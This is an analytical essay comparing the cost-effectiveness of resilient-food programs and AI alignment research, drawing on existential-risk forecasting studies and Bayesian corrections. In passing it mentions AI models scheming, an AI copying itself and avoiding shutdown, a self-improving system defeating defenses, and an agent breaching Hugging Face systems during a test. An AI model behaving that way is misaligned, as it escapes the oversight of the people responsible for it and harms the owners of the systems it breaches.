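Discussion should reduce disagreement if people are missing one another's evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much.

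Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when events could soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to find the cause in a smaller study. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

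The two medians were still 170-fold apart at the end, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, whatever the true value is. This is good evidence of order-of-magnitude errors, even among careful people who could summarize each other's arguments well. It doesn't establish errors of two orders of magnitude for everyone, and it doesn't show whether the skeptics' figure is too low or the other too high.

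Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The skeptics expected that AI would displace humans around 2450 as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group expected this around 2045. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100.

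The groups also reasoned differently, much as sequence thinking seems to differ from cluster thinking. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. One reader commented that people who predict a break with history may have to rely on longer arguments, which seems right but doesn't make those arguments more reliable.

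### Whether the errors are independent

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging their estimates makes the correction much smaller, because the correction grows exponentially with the error variance *v*. With an exponent of 2 and errors of one order of magnitude, the median falls by a factor of 200 for one estimate, but only 3.8 when the logarithms of four estimates are averaged. If half the error variance is shared, the factor for four estimates is 27, and adding more estimates can't reduce it below 14.

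Different groups keep naming AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics as the top threats. Independent errors as large as those in the simulation would usually put a different threat first each time, so either the rankings contain real information or the groups share their errors. titotal suspects that they share errors because a small, closely connected community overestimated the risk from AI early on and its members influenced most of the later estimates. Jack_S finds this implausible, because AI researchers with very different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also became worried, and several people identified the risk before anyone had ranked it.

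There is some evidence for shared errors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the tournament participants most concerned about AI were also more pessimistic about seemingly unrelated risks. It suggests that people who are generally too pessimistic may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, so some low estimates may come from people who haven't considered the arguments. Neither correlation shows which group has more accurate estimates.

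### Later forecasts and new evidence

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* examined 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

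Those results slightly favor the more worried group. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Participants' short-term accuracy also didn't correlate significantly with their views of long-term risk, so a funder can't use this record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Only aggregation clearly improved accuracy, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. That gain may not carry over to forecasts of extinction, where shared errors are probably larger.

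Newer forecasts have not brought agreement either. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact on society over the nine months to spring 2026, although a larger impact need not mean a greater risk of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a panel of experts who put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out GiveWell's shrinkage model in 2011. The experts were forecasting the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains, so their figure for extinction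 would be lower still.

The institute has also begun to publish catastrophe forecasts from a group of leading AI models, the best of which now approach superforecasters in accuracy. The models can update their forecasts quickly after new events. But they were trained on human writing, so they may well share human errors on questions that nobody has been able to check.

People close to the technology have become more alarmed in public. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such a figure and that its precision gives it unearned authority. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic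 loss of control in the very near term. Alone, these statements are weak evidence because they come from people who were already worried, but the observations behind them may be stronger evidence.

Jack_S lists several such observations, including signs of misaligned behavior and scheming in AI models, their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and research on how they could help someone engineer a pandemic. The skeptics in the 2023 study said this type of evidence would change their minds. One of the study's best test questions was whether evaluators would report dangerous capabilities by 2030, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the study estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

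How much such evidence should change a funder's view depends on the size of the errors in the original estimates. Suppose a threat has an estimated probability of 5%, and assume, only for illustration, that new observations are ten times as likely if its true probability is above 1% as if it is not. In titotal's main simulation, with errors of two orders of magnitude, these observations raise the chance that the true probability is above 1% from 0.03% to 0.3%. With errors of one order of magnitude and the minimum of 1 in 37,000, they raise it from 6.5% to 41%.

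## How the corrections change the comparison between resilience and alignment

The size of the errors and the choice of prior also determine how much of resilient foods' published lead over alignment research remains after correction. The survey-based 2022 model gave a 90% range of 2 to 2,000 points per million dollars for the average dollar of a food program, and 0.02 to 10 points for alignment research. (One point per million dollars is 10⁻¹² of humanity's potential per dollar, the unit the paper uses for its results.) The illustrative calculations below start from those two ranges, and none of the corrected figures comes from the paper.

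If both ranges are lognormal, the medians are 63 points for food and 0.45 for alignment, so the median for food is about 140 times the median for alignment. If the ranges describe estimation error, its standard deviation is 0.91 orders of magnitude for food and 0.82 for alignment. The two estimates are therefore about equally noisy, unlike estimates for a malaria program and a speculative grant.

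### One prior or two

Suppose a funder expects a typical grant against catastrophic risk to be worth one point per million dollars, whatever the field, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The shrinkage factors are then 0.55 for food and 0.60 for alignment. Multiplying the base-10 logs of the medians, 1.80 and −0.35, by these factors gives 0.98 and −0.21. The gap of 1.19 is a 16-fold lead for food.

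A different funder might use separate priors with the same spread, centered on 0.1 points for food and 10 points for alignment. The table gives results for both funders, with wide and narrow priors.

| Prior | Food, points | Alignment, points | Lead | Probability that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63 | 0.45 | Food, 140-fold | 96% |
| Common, one order of magnitude | 9.6 | 0.62 | Food, 16-fold | 90% |
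| Common, half an order | 2.6 | 0.80 | Food, 3-fold | 80% |
| Separate, one order | 3.4 | 1.6 | Food, 2-fold | 64% |
| Separate, half an order | 0.44 | 4.3 | Alignment, 10-fold | 5% |

The points are posterior medians. Posterior means give similar leads, because the two corrected distributions are about equally wide.

The common prior narrows food's lead over alignment but can't reverse it, because food's estimate is above the center, alignment's is below it, and shrinkage moves each toward the center without crossing it. The exact center hardly matters, since moving it from 1 point to 0.01 only reduces the lead from 16-fold to 12-fold.

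The reversal in the last row therefore comes from the priors. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the two options tie only if the alignment prior is centered about 600 times higher than the food prior. With a spread of half an order of magnitude, a fivefold difference is enough for a tie. If a funder swapped the two centers, expecting more from food than from alignment, food would be ahead by a factor of 100 or more with either spread.

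### Arguments about the prior

A common prior prevents the funder from settling the question by assumption, and a few figures can anchor it. ALLFED cites a rough estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, for a project to demonstrate that food production could scale up quickly in a nuclear winter. The estimate is $260 million for each 0.01% reduction in existential risk, or about 0.4 points per million dollars, with a 70% interval from 0.04 to 45 points. Rethink Priorities' funding bar was about 0.2 points, and Open Philanthropy's estimate for its last dollar was 0.005. One point is therefore a fairly generous center for the prior, although all these anchors are model estimates too.

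The objection to a common prior is that it may group interventions that have little in common. Someone could reasonably expect more from alignment research because AI may be the largest threat, and Denkenberger and colleagues agree that AI is the more important of the two problems. But the size of the risk is already an input to the alignment estimate, so raising the prior for the same reason would count it twice. A large problem can also offer poor returns on the next dollar if the field has already received billions.

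The case for a low prior on food resilience is that experienced funders have passed it over. In replies to *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025), ALLFED said that it had never received a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose teams had discussed the appeal and found no current fit. This is weak evidence, since Open Philanthropy gave no direct reason. Neglect can also be an argument for a high prior. If two fields are equally important and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth a hundred times as much in a field with a hundredth of the money. But a field may have little money because donors looked at it and were unimpressed, so a funder needs to know why others stayed away.

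The spread of the prior matters as much as its center. If the standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, 90% of grants are within a factor of seven of the center. If it is one order of magnitude, 90% are within a factor of 44. A narrow prior makes sense if funders keep moving money to the best opportunities, because this makes the value of the last dollar more similar across fields. That assumption seems optimistic for food resilience, which depends on very few donors. Denkenberger writes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of ALLFED's money for years, cut its support at the end of 2024 because its priorities had shifted toward AI safety.

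titotal's power laws differ in much the same way. An exponent of 2 gives a spread of 0.43 orders of magnitude, while 1.5 gives 0.87. Someone who found titotal's main simulation convincing should lean toward the narrow prior, and someone who thought it understated real differences should lean toward the wide one.

### The danger of shrinking twice

The published ranges express beliefs, so they may already include some of this skepticism. Their widths provide a partial check. In the lognormal model, combining an estimate with a prior always gives a distribution narrower than the prior. The published distributions are wider than the narrow prior's half an order of magnitude, so they can't already include it.

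The published distributions are slightly narrower than one order of magnitude, but a common prior one order of magnitude wide doesn't fit them either. Combining that prior with evidence would give food's published distribution only if the evidence alone implied about 50 billion points per million dollars, which is 50,000 times humanity's entire potential.

Some inputs already reflect skepticism, most clearly the chance of nuclear war, which the model lowered to account for 47 years without one. A funder who thinks the other inputs were chosen with similar care should apply a smaller correction. Under the wide common prior, treating only half of each published variance as error would leave food with a 34-fold lead instead of a 16-fold lead.

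### Errors outside the models

Some of the largest uncertainties lie outside the models, which is a reason to correct more. Suppose each estimate has an additional, independent error of one order of magnitude. Under the wide common prior, food's lead falls from 16-fold to 6-fold. Under the wide separate priors, food's 2-fold lead becomes a 3-fold lead for alignment, because noisier estimates give the priors more weight.

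An error that affects both estimates equally, however, does not change their ratio. Both submodels measure benefits as a share of humanity's potential, so if the future turns out to be worth a tenth of what people hope, both options lose nine tenths of their value. They would also lose value in equal proportion if later disasters undid most of the benefit of preventing any catastrophe now. If the additional error of one order of magnitude were entirely shared, food's lead under the wide common prior would stay at about 16-fold, although both corrected estimates would fall by more than a third. The shared error would still matter to a donor comparing either option with malaria nets.

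Early arrival of advanced AI would weaken the case for resilient foods more than the case for alignment research. According to the 2022 paper, resilient foods would stop being useful once such AI existed, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a bad harvest. If preparation stays useful for 5 years instead of the survey-based average of 20, the food program loses about three quarters of its benefit. Its lead over alignment research then falls from 16-fold to 7-fold under the wide common prior, and the two tie under the wide separate priors. Early arrival would also shorten the careers of new alignment researchers, but the cost of employing them would fall too.

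### Whether hardening works at all

The food program would be useful after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, regardless of what AI can do. The defenses against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks that Zaremba describes are meant partly for a world with dangerous AI, so their value may depend largely on how AI develops. If AI systems improve gradually, secure hospitals and power grids could block many of the ways they might do harm. But a system that rapidly improved itself might get around every defense, and then the money spent on them would achieve almost nothing.

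Suppose, with invented figures, that hardening is worth 40 points per million dollars if defenses work and zero if they don't. Alignment research is worth 4 points if defenses work and 8 if they don't, since there is then nothing else to rely on. If *p* is the chance that defenses work, the two options have equal expected value when

40*p* = 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 18%. At *p* = 30%, hardening has the higher expected value, 12 points to 6.8, even though it's the better option only 30% of the time.

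Lognormal shrinkage is unsuitable here because the estimate of 12 points is a weighted average of two cases, one worth 40 points and one worth zero. Shrinking that average toward one point with a factor of 0.55 gives about 4 points, which is not the value in either case. The funder should instead apply the skepticism to *p* and keep the two cases separate.

Recent incidents are weak evidence about *p*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The breach is a good reason to improve security against current AI systems, but it isn't evidence that the same measures would stop a far more capable one.

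### Cluster thinking about the same choice

People who have considered this choice disagree, and their views can serve as the perspectives in a cluster. In the 2022 model, food comes out ahead by a large factor. Buhl estimates a food project at about twice Rethink Priorities' general funding bar. Zaremba supports several kinds of resilience alongside alignment research, but not food. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that grantmaking argues that transformative AI may arrive soon and that spending on AI safety should grow quickly.

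Only the first two come with a ratio. In the table, Zaremba's position counts as neutral and Coefficient Giving's gets the maximum score in favor of alignment, both by assumption. Positive log ratios favor food, and ratios are capped at tenfold.

| Perspective | Who holds it | Log ratio | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness model | Denkenberger and colleagues, 2022 | 2.15 | 1.00 |
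| Comparison with a general funding bar | Buhl | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Several layers of defense | Zaremba | 0 | 0 |
| Urgency of AI risk | Coefficient Giving | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With equal weights, food leads 2.3-fold without the cap and 1.2-fold with it. The capped result is close to a tie, and a small change in the perspectives reverses it. For example, Denkenberger, the model's lead author, wrote more recently, in 2025, that AI safety should receive more money in total, but that the next dollar for resilience was still "competitive with AI safety". If this opinion replaces the model in the table, with a score of zero, alignment leads 1.5-fold. "Competitive" is a much weaker claim than 140-fold, or even 16-fold, so it seems that Denkenberger doesn't take the model's ratio literally either.

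The comparison could also include the view of someone who cares only about people alive today. The 2022 paper estimates that AI safety work costs $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved, and that preparing for a 10% food shortfall costs $0.20 to $400, about 50 times less at the midpoints. Including this view would raise food's capped lead to 1.8-fold, but the food figure comes from earlier work by Denkenberger, so one research group would then have two of the five votes.

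Outside evaluations of food resilience are less favorable than ALLFED's own. ALLFED lists several, including one by the research group CEARCH that estimated policy advocacy to be about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity. A commenter on the emergency appeal estimated that similar advocacy was only 4 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Nuño Sempere disagreed strongly with ALLFED's figures but thought the case for an organization in this area was relatively solid. A cluster thinker could conclude from these evaluations that food resilience deserves some money, but it would be much harder to justify moving most of the alignment budget there.

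### What has changed since 2022

The alignment submodel used an estimate of about 500 researchers in the field by the time risky systems arrived. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count relies on team pages and published work, and one commenter suspected that it was too low by 50% to 100%. The number of technical staff had been growing by 21% a year. In the model, a larger field makes each new researcher less valuable and increases food's lead.

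Funding has grown faster. The 2022 paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The entries for all funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice.

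The model already included much of this growth, because it estimated the value of alignment research after $3 billion of spending. That figure equals 500 researchers at $6 million each. Headcount and funding are therefore largely two measures of the same input, and a funder should not correct for both. If total spending eventually reached $10 billion instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns would reduce the value of the next dollar to 30% of the model's figure.

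The cost of a researcher has probably risen too. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that had about 10 full-time staff in the 2025 count. Even if Redwood grew to 50 people, this would be about $700,000 per person a year, whereas the model's $6 million covers a whole career. Some of the extra money buys computing power that makes each researcher more productive, so the cost of a given amount of research has probably risen less than the cost per researcher.

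More money may be coming. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion annually for all causes. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, argues that a shortage of people who can assess projects already holds back most of the money intended for AI safety. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If that is right, another dollar for alignment may sit unused for some time, and hiring a good grantmaker could be worth more than a large donation.

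The opposing argument is that nobody else would pay for some of this work. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger says that infrastructure such as Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and that government AI safety institutes have had difficulty keeping staff. The value of another dollar may therefore have fallen less than the growth in funding suggests.

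Funding for food resilience has moved in the opposite direction. ALLFED halved its programs and team in 2025. To sustain its core work for a year, it needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders. This supports the claim that useful projects lack money. The published 400-fold ratio for the next dollar should still be lowered, because it assumed total past spending of less than $1 million. If the total were $10 million, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much as at $1 million, assuming logarithmic returns.

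The neglect argument doesn't extend to resilience in the broad sense. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to cyberdefense, according to The Straits Times, and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

ALLFED also now expects nuclear war to be less severe than it previously did. In its median scenario for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia, crop yields fall by about 35% because of the climate and about 20% because of shortages of fertilizer and other supplies, and trade breaks down widely. The combined yield loss is about 48%. That is still far beyond anything in modern history, but it is less than the near-total collapse that the earlier work emphasized, so it should lower the estimate of lasting damage and therefore the value of preparing.

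Newer forecasts of the risk from AI itself are both higher and lower than the 2022 model's, whose mean inputs imply a risk of about 5% over a century. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with an estimate of 20% by 2100, which would raise the value of alignment research almost fourfold and reduce food's uncorrected lead to just under 40-fold. The skeptics' estimate of 0.12% would increase that lead to more than 6,000-fold. Greater danger from AI could also strengthen the case for resilience, since Denkenberger expects AI to raise the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure.

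### Which measurements would help most

How much a funder should pay to reduce the noise depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the foundation plans to give its $10 million to the option with the higher posterior mean, but could first commission a second, independent estimate for food that is as noisy as the first. Under the wide separate priors, where food's posterior mean is about twice alignment's, the new estimate could easily change the choice and would be worth up to about $450,000. Perfect knowledge of both true values would be worth about $1.9 million under the same priors. Under the wide common prior, the new estimate would be worth less than $1,000 because it would almost never change the choice. These figures assume that every dollar given to an option does the same amount of good.

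To help decide what to study, the table divides the variance of the survey-based food model among its inputs, using the published ranges and assuming the inputs are independent and lognormal.

| Input | Share of variance, nuclear war | Share of variance, 10% shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of the catastrophe | 45% | 6% |
| Lasting damage to humanity's potential | 27% | 66% |
| Share of the damage that preparation averts | 15% | 16% |
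| Years for which preparation stays useful | 7% | 7% |
| Cost of the program | 5% | 5% |

The sensitivity analysis by Denkenberger and colleagues points to the same inputs. The survey-based version was most sensitive to the lasting damage from a 10% shortfall, and Sandberg's version to the annual chance of nuclear war.

ALLFED has proposed a $100,000 experiment to grow crops in a chamber that imitates nuclear winter, and a larger field pilot costing $200,000 to $600,000. These experiments can improve the estimates of cost and of how much damage preparation would avert. Those two inputs account for only about a fifth of the variance in either column, so the experiments would not reduce the uncertainty in the comparison much, even if they are valuable as preparation.

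The lasting damage from a food shortfall looks like a better target, because Sandberg's estimate of it and the survey's differ by a factor of more than 400. Denkenberger and colleagues recommend better methods of collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. They rank this above pilot projects, but below theoretical work on how to compare interventions against different risks and below other methods of making the comparison. Expert discussion may not produce agreement, as the long debates about AI risk showed, but a 400-fold gap between so few people could come partly from different readings of the question.

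The easiest alignment input to measure is the size of the field, and knowing it exactly would narrow the 800-fold range of the simplified alignment chain to about 500-fold. The effect of doubling the work matters more, but the 2022 model took its range for that input from earlier, unpublished work. A larger and more careful survey of people inside and outside the field would be a cheap first step. It would at least show how much of the range comes from disagreement between experts and how much from doubts they all share.
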